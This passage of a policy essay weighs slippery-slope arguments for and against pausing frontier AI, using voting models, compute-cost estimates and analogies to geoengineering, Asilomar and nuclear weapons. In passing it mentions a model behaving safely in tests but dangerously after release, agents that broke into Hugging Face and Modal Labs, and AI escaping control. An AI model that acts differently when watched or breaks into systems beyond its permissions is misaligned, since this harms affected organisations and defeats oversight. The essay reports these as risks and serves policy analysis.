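A defender of Amodei could fairly reply that governments and companies could have done all this without stopping any training, and that six months is very little time for a treaty. His claim remains plausible for alignment experiments but is doubtful for institutions, where an early start would have been useful with or without a pause.

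His argument could also be used to justify waiting until 2028, because researchers will presumably learn more from that year's models than from those of 2026. Amodei avoids this problem by naming a danger he expects within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who says it is too early to pause should likewise be able to say what would justify a pause.

### Waiting for another warning

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, asks governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In this debate, a warning shot is an incident that does limited harm and persuades people to prevent something worse.

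Miotti uses "waiting" differently from Arrow and Fisher, so their advice may look more opposed than it is. Arrow and Fisher mean postponing the irreversible step, whereas Miotti means a government waiting for a warning shot while developers continue. In the example, that is the same as proceeding now and hoping for a chance to stop.

The value of that hope depends on *w*, the chance that, if the system is dangerous, a warning comes early enough and people act on it. If we ignore any damage from the warning itself, continuing is worth 4.5 + 5*w*. Pausing is worth 3.5 + 5*q*, where *q* is the chance of learning the answer during the pause. Pausing is better only if *q* exceeds *w* by more than 0.2, so someone who expects clear, timely warnings can reasonably prefer to continue.

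*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that *w* is low because an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. Any survivable disaster will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people may then fix that system and carry on towards superintelligence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that many people are waiting for more evidence partly because current AI has done much less harm than predicted.

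*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful, questioning the older assumption that AI would become unstoppable soon after it became dangerous. AI abilities have turned out to be uneven, and takeoff may be slow or fizzle out, so a system could do serious damage in one area while remaining beatable in others. It also argues that preparation could make ambiguous warnings more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes one such effort, a framework for tracking signs of lost control and reporting them to policymakers.

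The incidents of 2026 partly test the two views, and the result lies between them. People eventually noticed the incidents, which led to a pause in a set of tests at AISI and contributed to calls for a slowdown from the heads of several companies. By early December, though, they had not led to a binding limit on AI research in the United States. A government that wants to wait for the next warning could at least decide beforehand what kind of incident would make it act and what it would do.

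Miotti has another argument, which doesn't depend on warnings. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he says there is still time for an enforceable ban, but that it is running out. Today the most advanced AI needs data centres large enough to see from space and chips made almost entirely by one company in Taiwan, on machines from one company in the Netherlands. Inspectors can find all of these. He fears that within a few years, better algorithms and hardware may let people build superintelligence with so little equipment that monitoring becomes impossible.

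People can check this explanation of how it could become too late. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated, it will fall by a factor of about 180 in five years, and cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. However, the estimate covers language models that people already know how to build, and nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence needs. A ban on the research would probably slow the improvement in algorithms if most researchers obeyed it.

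Even if Miotti is right about the time limit, a permanent ban needs further support. In the example, giving up the system for good is worth 0, which beats proceeding only if the risk is above about 9%. Miotti presumably thinks it is far higher, since he thinks no technical solution is in sight. People who put it at 5% can still accept much of his reasoning. Registering chips and inspecting data centres while they are easy to find would keep a later ban possible, and governments could start both before deciding whether they want one.

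## The reverse slope: from a pause to a permanent ban or mass surveillance

A register of AI chips would not itself stop anyone's research, but it would make a later ban easier to enforce, much as a gun register makes confiscation easier. People who oppose restrictions can therefore reasonably ask what it would lead to. Their arguments are reverse slopes, in which the first step is a restriction and the feared outcome is a permanent ban, a surveillance state or a more dangerous race than the one the restriction interrupted.

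Several of these arguments come from a 2023 debate on pausing AI, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Schelling fences, reviewed the debate in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. The participants agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. Two of them, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, opposed most kinds of pause. Barnett argued that a pause might never end, and Belrose argued that it would backfire.

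### From a short pause to a permanent ban

Barnett's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Governments pause frontier AI for a limited time.
2. When the time is up, they extend the pause.
3. They keep extending it, or replace it with rules so strict that hardly anyone can comply.
4. The pause lasts indefinitely, which takes more and more international coercion, or it collapses and AI leaps ahead.

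Step 2 is plausible. If governments will lift a pause only once somebody has proved that the next models are safe, the pause may last a very long time, because nobody knows how to prove that. A model could behave safely during safety tests and dangerously after its release.

Some supporters of a pause unintentionally supply evidence for Barnett's argument. *AI pause the case for ASAP* suggests that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later. The essay presents this as an advantage, but Barnett's argument needs the same effect to explain how one pause would lead to further restrictions.

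Other supporters want the pause to last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a "Plan A" in which a global pause would ideally last for decades while people work on alignment or "fortify" the pause so that it can continue indefinitely. These supporters are already asking for a long pause, so they don't need a slippery slope to reach one. Dean Ball, who signed a letter calling for pacing, wants something far milder. In a post quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball describes a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Whether a pause would grow depends a good deal on which of these supporters decides the terms of an extension.

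The weakest link is step 3, because governments would have to choose the pause again and again. An expiry date makes this harder. Suppose a legislature is so divided that in any year it has only a 20% chance of passing a given bill on AI. A pause that expires every year unless the legislature renews it has a 0.8% chance of surviving three votes. A pause that lasts until the legislature repeals it has a 51% chance of surviving the same three years. (The first figure is too low if the votes are linked, since a majority that renewed the pause once can probably do it again.)

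According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, a New York executive order has suspended for up to one year state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. If the order lapses on time, that will be mild evidence against Barnett's argument.

Competition between countries is another obstacle to step 3. Alexander had remarked that California more or less banned new housing without a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible. Barnett replied that a housing ban can have exceptions, whereas a US ban on AI achieves little if someone can train the same AI in Switzerland. He meant this to show how radical an indefinite pause would be, but it also makes the slide less likely, because every country capable of building advanced AI would have to keep renewing the pause while its rivals were tempted to quit.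 In Barnett's example of nuclear power, strict regulators all but stopped new construction in the United States for decades. A single country could over-regulate AI in the same way, but the rest of the world would still have AI.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. If AI is so valuable, they are unlikely to forget about it. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison is a good one if AI is seriously dangerous, but someone who puts the danger at 1% will see a pause as unnecessary and harmful.

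### From a computing limit to surveillance

A weakly enforced restriction can create demand for harsh enforcement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* explains this with an example in which marijuana is legal and voters can ban it with either light enforcement or intrusive searches and severe penalties. Any change needs 55% of the vote, and Volokh invented the vote shares in the example.

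| Share | Ranking | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, A, B | Wants as little restriction as possible |
| 20% | 0, B, A | Dislikes the ban, but dislikes contempt for the law more |
| 20% | A, 0, B | Likes a mild ban, hates harsh enforcement |
| 10% | A, B, 0 | Likes a mild ban, hates having none |
| 10% | B, 0, A | Dislikes marijuana, but dislikes contempt for the law more |
| 30% | B, A, 0 | Wants to stop marijuana by any means |

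A proposal to go straight from 0 to B gets 50% and fails, but the mild ban gets 60%. Once it is law, harsh enforcement also gets 60%, because the second group, which never wanted a ban, would rather see the police enforce it than see people ignore it. A proposal to legalise marijuana again then gets only 50%. Nobody's ranking has changed. A real example from Volokh is William Howard Taft, the former US president, who opposed Prohibition because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Once it was law, he was willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

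The same thing could happen with a limit on training compute. Under A, companies report their own training runs and nobody checks. Under B, inspectors work inside the data centres and executives who cheat go to prison. Suppose one company secretly exceeds the limit and outsells the companies that obey it. People who thought the limit was foolish may find it intolerable that only honest companies bear it. Those companies have a stronger reason to want inspectors, because they lose customers with every violation. A company could sensibly lobby against the limit and, after losing, lobby for strict enforcement.

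Volokh lists several things that reinforce this tendency, and two of them fit AI well. The first is that a ban on marijuana drives out law-abiding dealers and attracts criminal ones, so the public has less sympathy for those who remain. Similarly, if careful laboratories stop their largest training runs, the laboratories that carry on will look much worse. The second is that politicians find it easier to say that a law needs more enforcement than to admit it was a mistake.

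So far the argument leads only to inspectors in data centres. According to a comment in *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios*, a pause on frontier models would affect "a very small number of parties with large quantities of GPUs", the chips used for training. Inspectors would need to know what those chips were being used for, but they wouldn't need to read people's private communications.

Enforcing a limit on AI training would require wider surveillance over time because training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If the computing power it needs halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $190 in ten years. A limit meant to prevent it would then have to cover ordinary computers. If a pause also slowed research on algorithms, so that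 the computing power needed halved only every 32 months, the run would cost about $460,000, which a small company could afford but a hobbyist could not. Slowing the research would therefore considerably postpone the need for wide surveillance. But people can do much of that research through small experiments and conversation, and policing those would itself be intrusive.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from inspecting companies to inspecting everybody. If the table included a proposal C that let inspectors search home computers, it would pass with the support of all of the 60% who preferred B to A. But it would fail if it lost more than five percentage points of that support, and the 20% who never liked the limit may well oppose it when the computers are their own. Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten: people who dislike AI enough to ban it won't support a ban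 that interferes with their laptops. He called worrying about a world dictatorship "silly", since global treaties normally fail because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work.

David Manheim, another participant in the debate, pointed out that treaties have limited nuclear weapons to some extent and that none has led to global tyranny. This is good evidence that governments can inspect a few large, expensive sites without becoming police states. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which the dangerous project costs $190, since nobody has had to keep nuclear weapons away from hobbyists. Arms control has also survived several countries acquiring the bomb, whereas Barnett thinks a ban on AI would have to hold without exception.

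Volokh's remedy is to couple A with upfront assurances that voters will reject B. For AI, it might work better to enforce a narrow limit properly from the start, so that nobody sees companies flout it, and to write into the law that inspectors may enter only sites above a certain size. But once people can train dangerous models at smaller sites, the limit stops working, and its supporters have to abandon it or break the promise about inspections. For this reason, most participants in the 2023 debate accepted that a pause would have to be temporary. When Alexander tried drastic restrictions on computing in an online forecasting model, the latest arrival date it gave for transformative AI was 2070, compared with 2040 by default.

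### Into less careful hands

Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. Her chain is:

1. One or more Western countries pause AI development.
2. Research moves to illegal laboratories and to countries without a pause, and the least safety-conscious researchers go with it.
3. Countries outside the pause start to catch up, while chips keep improving everywhere.
4. Political pressure ends the pause abruptly.
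5. Developers use all the accumulated hardware improvements at once, and AI becomes much more capable before anyone can correct its faults.

Competition drives the middle of this chain. Amodei relies on the same driver when he writes that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". For a pause by one country, steps 2 and 3 are quite convincing. They are much less so for a pause that binds China and that inspectors can verify, so this part of Belrose's argument is better at ruling out national pauses than global ones. (She thought a global pause was unlikely, and that a successful one would involve some degree of tyranny, which leads back to the previous chain.)

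Step 5 is the weakest step in the argument when the pause is short. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, developers could buy about 15% more computing power for the same money after a six-month pause, and 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Companies might also keep buying chips to serve their customers. If their computing power kept tripling every year, as it has recently, they would have 1.7 times as much after six months and 243 times as much after five years, though it is hard to see who would finance five years of such growth while large training runs were illegal.

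People who worry about this call the accumulated computing power an overhang. Using it wouldn't necessarily take AI beyond the point it would have reached without a pause, but developers would miss the experience of testing and correcting the models in between. A government could preserve some of that experience by raising the limit in stages. For example, it could release a sixteenfold overhang in four doublings over a year, one every three months. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage an orderly exit with rivals close behind. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also took part in the debate, worried that the United States would notice China catching up and abandon a pause that was supposed to last until AI was safe.

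*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to Anton Leicht, treats the overhang as a minor problem compared with the acceleration that will come when AI does research without people. If that is right, a sudden jump in AI capabilities is a danger with or without a pause.

### Could research restart?

Other opponents of a pause fear that AI progress would stall afterwards, almost the reverse of a jump. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, published on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that the only fundamental forces pushing AI forward are Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and growing investment. Because investment depends on momentum and market mood, wolajacy expects that a pause would scare investors off and "probably equals an AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up. Restarting would then be difficult.

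Even on these assumptions, the argument implies a delay more than a permanent loss, because chips would still improve. If computing power triples each year, developers get ten times as much in about 2.1 years. If spending stayed flat and only the price of computing fell, at the rate assumed above, they would need 8.3 years, which is a long wait for anyone who hopes AI will cure their disease.

Unlike wolajacy, who fears that nobody will restart the research after a pause, Leicht worries about who would restart it. As summarised in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, his essay "Press Play To Continue" holds that AI development is going rather well, with little overhang, several competing developers, and democracies in control of the chip supply chain. In a response to his critic, Leicht says he expects a pause to hurt AI companies and their investors substantially, but he is confident that somebody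 would resume the work, because everyone now knows that advanced AI is feasible. He says the next attempt might be led by a government, use methods chosen to escape the attention of a pause movement, and depend less on the international supply chain that makes controls possible today.

The critic objects that Leicht treats a pause as a new random draw from possible futures, when its purpose is to gain time to improve this one. Leicht called this fair and said the essay hadn't developed the point well. He also worries that campaigners will popularise the idea of a pause and then lose control of the details. He thinks the likely result is a pause by the United States alone, without export controls or limits on how companies use their models internally. The critic expects national security officials to prevent that. Leicht finds this far too specific to rely on, and he has a point, since it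 requires officials strong enough to delay a popular pause but who don't simply block it altogether.

Both restart arguments assume that a pause would frighten investors, and 2026 provided some evidence on that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. Nothing like an AI winter followed. But these interruptions were short, and investors had good reason to expect business to resume. They wouldn't have that reason in a worldwide pause with no end date. The June episode also doesn't fully support either side, because the restriction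 on Anthropic ended within weeks but the government extended its restrictions to a second company.

A company can make restarting easier by planning for it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a pausing company move staff to alignment and product work instead of laying them off, and resume training if other companies don't pause too. The company would keep its researchers and its income. Lifland likewise wants the United States to resume development if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, though as slowly as it can without losing. Both plans give a pause a way to end, but they depend on judgement. Irving concedes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, as a conditional pause would require them to do.

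The overhang and the winter are also hard to combine in one argument. If investors flee and companies stop buying chips, little unused computing power builds up, and if a great deal does build up, restarting is easy. An opponent of a pause can say that one or the other will happen and add the two probabilities, but most evidence for a jump caused by an overhang is evidence against a winter.

### Are the two slopes symmetrical?

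The two slopes differ most clearly in how competition affects them. It pushes developers towards uncontrolled AI even if nobody wants that outcome, but it works against a permanent worldwide ban, because any country that left the ban could gain a great deal. Anyone who thinks competition is too strong for companies to stop later should therefore doubt that a ban would last long. Barnett can answer that this is why a lasting ban would need a police state, but the police state would have to overcome the same competition.

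Supporters of a pause face a similar consistency test. They tend to say that people will fail to stop AI later but will manage to restart it when it is safe. Grace complains that opponents of a stop act as if present society were much better at making decisions than future society, and one could say the same of the demand to stop now because later people won't. A good answer has to identify something that takes the decision away from later people. An AI that escapes control or a police state that silences its critics would do that, but an ordinary law that needs renewing would not.

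A slippery-slope argument in either direction depends on how much the first step adds to the risk, so opponents of a pause have to compare the risk of mass surveillance with a pause to the risk without one. Surveillance states may spread either way, and AI might help them. Quintin Pope argued in the same 2023 debate that the biggest threat from AI is that it centralises power, since AI could serve a dictator more loyally than people do. If so, unrestricted AI also raises the risk of tyranny, and a pause might lower the overall risk.

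Extinction is worse than a permanent ban, but such a ban could still be disastrous. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, Alexander put the chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50%, mostly because of engineered diseases and social decline. Grace calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation, which is hard to reconcile with estimates like these.

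The table uses Alexander's figures to show how high the chance of a pause becoming permanent would have to be for proceeding to be safer. The calculation assumes that proceeding carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that a temporary pause would lower that risk.

| Risk after a temporary pause | If a world without AI has a 50% risk | If it has a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 15% | 14% | 50% |
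| 19% | 3% | 17% |

The 50% column is generous to opponents of a pause, because it counts a society in decline as equal to an extinct one. If a world without AI has a risk below 20%, even a permanent ban is safer than proceeding. Someone who expects a pause to achieve very little, on the other hand, should reject it over quite a small chance that it becomes permanent. (The table leaves out the benefits of AI, as well as war and surveillance, which would all count in favour of proceeding.)

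Reversibility mostly favours a pause, because a later government can repeal a ban, whereas extinction is permanent. But a pause can also do irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a cure, and a surveillance agency may outlast the pause that created it. A worldwide dictatorship might be nearly as permanent as extinction, so the comparison depends heavily on whether inspecting companies would lead to inspecting everybody.

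Some preparations for a pause commit nobody to either slope. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* recommends "low-regret" measures that would make pacing possible later and do little damage if the risks turn out to be overblown. Neither side has supplied all the evidence needed to go further. Supporters of a pause have to show what people would do with the time and how much that would lower the risk, and say in advance what would end the pause. Opponents who predict a permanent ban have to explain why governments would keep renewing the pause while their rivals were tempted to leave. Those who predict mass surveillance have to explain why voters would accept inspectors in their own homes.

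## What past technologies show

Both sides in the debate about AI cite past attempts to stop or slow dangerous research, often the same ones. Supporters of a pause cite the treaty that has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, while their opponents point out that nine countries have the bomb.

A past case is useful evidence only to the extent that it resembles AI research in what motivated people to continue, whether they could undo a step, and how easily outsiders could check their work. The 14-day limit on embryo research, for example, is a poor guide to how AI companies would behave, because hardly anyone loses a market by obeying it.

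A past technology that resembles AI in only one respect can support only part of an argument about AI. Nuclear inspections suggest that inspectors could monitor a few large data centres, but not that anyone would stop voluntarily. Prohibition failed partly because people could make alcohol at home, so its failure is only weak evidence that a limit on enormous training runs would fail. It would be stronger evidence if training became cheap enough to do at home.

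| Case | Main drivers | Can people undo it? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Commercial and national rivalry, AI that speeds up the work | Yes, until a system escapes or people depend on it | Large training runs, yes; research, with difficulty |
| Solar geoengineering | Global warming, scientific careers, lately investors | Stopping suddenly would be dangerous | Full-scale use, yes; small tests, hardly |
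| Genetic engineering in 1974 | Scientific competition | Not if a harmful organism spreads | Partly, through funding and publications |
| Nuclear weapons | War and national rivalry | People can dismantle bombs but not forget how to build them | Fairly well |
| Making viruses more dangerous | Curiosity, preparation for pandemics | Not if a virus escapes | Poorly outside publicly funded work |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Mostly curiosity | Probably not after a release | Poorly, but few laboratories have the skills |
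| Euthanasia | Suffering patients, court rulings | The law, yes; a death, no | Fairly well where doctors report cases |

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most discussed version is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to imitate the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. It could begin to lower temperatures within months, but it might also shift rainfall, helping some regions and harming others. Stopping abruptly would be dangerous because greenhouse gases would have kept accumulating, and decades of suppressed warming could arrive quickly.

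Most of the research so far has used computer models, which can't harm the climate. Critics want to limit it anyway because they expect research to lead to use. *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow 2023) collects the drivers they have proposed: our culture tends to develop whatever technology it can, scientists want their projects to continue, people like to justify money they have already spent, and a research programme creates institutions and lobbyists with an interest in the next stage. Philosophers call the combination institutional momentum. All of these drivers also exist at AI companies, where far more money is involved.

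In *The Slippery Slope(s) in Climate Engineering Research*, Stelzer and Schäfer distinguish this slope from another, on which the prospect of a technical fix weakens efforts to cut emissions. This second slope could do harm even if nobody used the technology. A rough counterpart in AI would be a company that relaxes its safety efforts today because it expects future models to solve alignment. The two slopes need different evidence, and a regulator who could reliably prevent the use of geoengineering would do little to prevent weaker emissions policy.

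### Callies's objections

The philosopher Daniel Callies rejects the argument from research to use. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, sets it out like this:

1. If we research stratospheric aerosol injection, it will lead to deployment.
2. We have decisive moral reasons not to deploy it.
3. Therefore, we ought not to research it.

Callies accepts that there are serious reasons against deployment, but a serious reason is not decisive if it can be outweighed by stronger ones. A surgeon, for example, has a serious reason not to amputate a patient's leg but sometimes should do it anyway.

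Callies has two doubts about step 1. Research often leads nowhere, as in the drug industry, where only about one compound in nine gets from research to development. People also sometimes develop a technology without using it, as when South Africa built a working nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. On step 2, he thinks deploying the technology now would clearly be wrong, but that nobody knows enough to rule it out for ever without more research.

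The drug example supports Callies less than it seems to. Companies drop many compounds because trials show that they don't work or aren't safe, and a regulator can block the rest. Callies observed in 2019 that geoengineering research had no such regulatory body. His figure shows that research can stop where somebody looks for reasons to stop it and has the power to do so. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, dispute the common description of the field as ungoverned and find a fairly rich collection of rules and initiatives, though mostly in the global North. None of these amounts to a drug regulator, however. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither.

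Callies wants to add the missing checks. He suggests stage gates, at which a regulator decides whether a project may move from the laboratory to field trials and then to small-scale use, perhaps only by a unanimous vote. He also mentions a proposal for two rival teams, one to design the best system it can and the other to find faults in that system. He wants the public to have a formal say in case insiders fail to stop work they should.

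His doubt about step 2 partly applies to AI. Superintelligence might turn out well, so an opponent can't just assume there are decisive reasons never to build it. The reasons against losing control of it are much closer to decisive. A warning about AI research should therefore name loss of control as the feared outcome, and then show that the research leads to that outcome and not just to very capable AI.

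### The precautionary reading

Andow thinks that Callies refuted a claim few critics should be making. Some critics did write that deployment would follow research "inexorably", but that is hard to take literally. In Andow's version, the worry is that once a research programme is running, the decision whether to deploy will depend too little on the moral reasons against deploying. For instance, scientists might discover that the technology would ruin the monsoon and governments might deploy it anyway, or scientists might never investigate that risk.

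Andow combines this worry with the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people needn't wait for certainty before they act against a possible catastrophe. It has many versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Andow's is stronger:

1. There is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated programme of geoengineering research will create this kind of momentum and so end in catastrophe.
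2. The right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, including not doing the thing that poses the threat.
3. So people should take precautions, and should not set up such a programme unless effective regulation can counter the momentum.

This standard can be met with much less evidence than Callies requires. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported "low agreement" in 2022 on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow replies that the panel assessed the wrong thing, because experts who disagree about whether a slope exists might still agree that the threat of one is credible.

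Applying the principle can also lead to a different decision than comparing averages. In the earlier example of a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous, proceeding averaged 4.5, while waiting averaged 3.5 if developers learned nothing in the meantime. Someone who applies the principle and considers a 5% chance a credible threat would still refuse to proceed.

Andow leaves two difficulties to others, since the article defends a reading of the argument and not the principle itself. The first is deciding what makes a threat credible. If any possibility will do, the principle forbids almost everything, which was LaFollette's objection to apocalyptic slippery slopes. The second is that precautions can create threats of their own. A country that forbids research into geoengineering may end up using geoengineering in a panic thirty years later without knowing what it does. Opponents of an AI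 pause can likewise describe a credible route from a pause to a surveillance state. When there is a credible catastrophe on each side, people can't use the principle alone to choose between them and must again compare how likely, large and permanent each one is.

Andow's version is still an improvement for warnings about AI, because people can investigate it. Nobody can show that automated AI research must end in disaster, but people can examine whether companies change their plans when the safety evidence is bad. The delays and weakened promises of recent years already provide some evidence.

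### What became of SCoPEx

The best-known attempt to take this research outdoors was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), proposed in 2014. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate into the stratosphere, less material than a typical plane flight emits, and instruments would observe how the particles behaved. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes what happened from the perspective of a member of the advisory committee that Harvard set up in 2019.

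In 2021 the team planned a flight over Kiruna in northern Sweden to test the balloon platform without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, objected that there were "no acceptable reasons" for conducting the project in Sweden or anywhere else, and the team called off the flight. In late 2023 the team told the advisory committee that it meant to suspend the project, according to the committee's closing statement in Lockley's *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024). Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended. Frumkin and Peng's *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* reported that the university turned the platform over to unrelated research. Harvard continued its other work on solar geoengineering.

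Callies can cite SCoPEx as support. The project had famous scientists, a prestigious university and ten years of effort behind it, yet it never released a particle. But critics of research can answer that it stopped because people like them treated a harmless test flight as the first step on a slippery slope. David Keith, one of the project's two founders, complained that the experiment "got blown out of proportion" and resembled many others in environmental science. He was surely right about its physical effects, but his opponents were objecting to what might come afterwards.

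Keith also answered the fear that geoengineering research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. He called the concern legitimate but compared it to opposing airbags because they encourage careless driving. The comparison holds only if geoengineering would prevent more harm than the weaker emissions cuts would cause, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

SCoPEx had an independent committee to advise on public engagement, although Harvard set it up rather late. The University of Washington had no formal process for consulting the public before it began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, in 2024. The city council stopped that experiment too, although independent studies found no danger to health or the environment. Talati reports that some scientists now wonder whether they should be less open about their work. If they do become less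 open, a successful campaign against one visible experiment will have made later ones harder to monitor. Campaigners against AI research also have to consider this risk.

### From an uphill struggle to a summit

*'Slippery slope' or 'uphill struggle'?* (Bellamy and Healey, 2018) describes a one-day workshop in London where sixteen people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups imagined the next twenty years of four climate technologies. Two groups considered stratospheric aerosol injection. Both expected research to continue, mainly on computers, and one doubted that anybody would ever deploy the technology. The workshop identified so many obstacles that Bellamy and Healey recommended encouraging research instead of constraining it. However, the workshop can't test whether a slippery slope exists, because participants might fail to foresee institutional momentum.

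The obstacles have since shrunk. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, only a few years after hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of such research. Britain is spending £56.8 million on a research programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Stardust Solutions, a start-up founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles.

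Stardust is an example of the lobby that critics of research predicted. It told reporters that it was pursuing research and development, not deployment. But it has also hired a Washington lobbying firm and wants governments as customers, according to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, says in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that the company planned to start releasing particles from aircraft in 2026. In December, Kushnir (2026) and three co-authors, one of them a founder of Stardust, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools any decision would need. They may be right about the tools, but their argument is also part of the lobbying.

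How strongly people want the next step depends on the kind of research. Harvard could use its balloon for something else, but Stardust's investors will presumably see little return unless some government eventually buys what the company makes, so they have a much stronger reason to want that step. AI companies are much more like Stardust than Harvard in this respect.

Still, the timing doesn't show that research caused the new interest. Stardust began before Harvard gave up, and Heatmap News attributes the summit mostly to despair about the climate, now that the United Nations regards limiting warming to 1.5°C as out of reach. If warming drives both geoengineering research and the wish to use geoengineering, the two will rise together even if neither causes the other. Anyone who cites geoengineering as a slippery slope needs to separate the effect of research from the effect of warming, and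 nobody has done so convincingly.

Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, found that plans for early deployment involve about ten million times as much material as the largest proposed experiments. That is seven tenfold increases, which leaves room for several stopping points between experiments and deployment. Nemet sees value in tests of intermediate size but accepts that they might make deployment more likely whatever they reveal. To guard against this, Nemet proposes "exit ramps", conditions set in advance under which a testing programme must stop. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, similarly lists 45 research activities chosen to establish whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly or should rule it out.

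Full-scale solar geoengineering would be easy to see. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 150 specially built aircraft and $18 billion a year, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. With AI, the gap between research and full-scale use is smaller and harder to see, because each frontier model is only a few times larger than the one before and a company can use it for AI research inside its own buildings.

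Governments may also exploit the vague boundary between research and use. *Who decides?* (2026), from ARIA, the agency that runs the British programme, describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other actors negotiating over stratospheric injection. None of the simulations produced an agreed framework. Some participants used the lack of an accepted line between research and deployment to protect their own country's experiments. They were only playing roles, but real governments would have the same excuse, and would probably use it if negotiators tried to limit AI research while allowing AI products.

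### The biologists' pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape, live in people's intestines and give them cancer. In July 1974, eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

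As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. About seven months later, roughly 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, after research had made the danger look small. In one set of experiments, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus.

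Supporters of an AI pause like this case because scientists stopped voluntarily, used the time and started again. It is also a counterexample to the claim that pauses never end. Opponents reply that the danger was imaginary, and James Watson later regretted signing the letter. But nobody could have known in 1974 whether the danger was real, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice for finding out.

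Asilomar's drivers were much weaker than those in AI. The scientists were competing for discoveries, most of them depended on public grants that a government could withdraw, and there was hardly any industry yet. Checking was also weak, and it failed badly in the Soviet Union, which was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. That programme later used genetic engineering. Berg's letter could not stop it, because a voluntary pause works only on people who want to be trusted.

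### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone could produce one, and assigned his patent to the British navy to keep the idea secret. When news spread in early 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he feared a German bomb and asked physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway.

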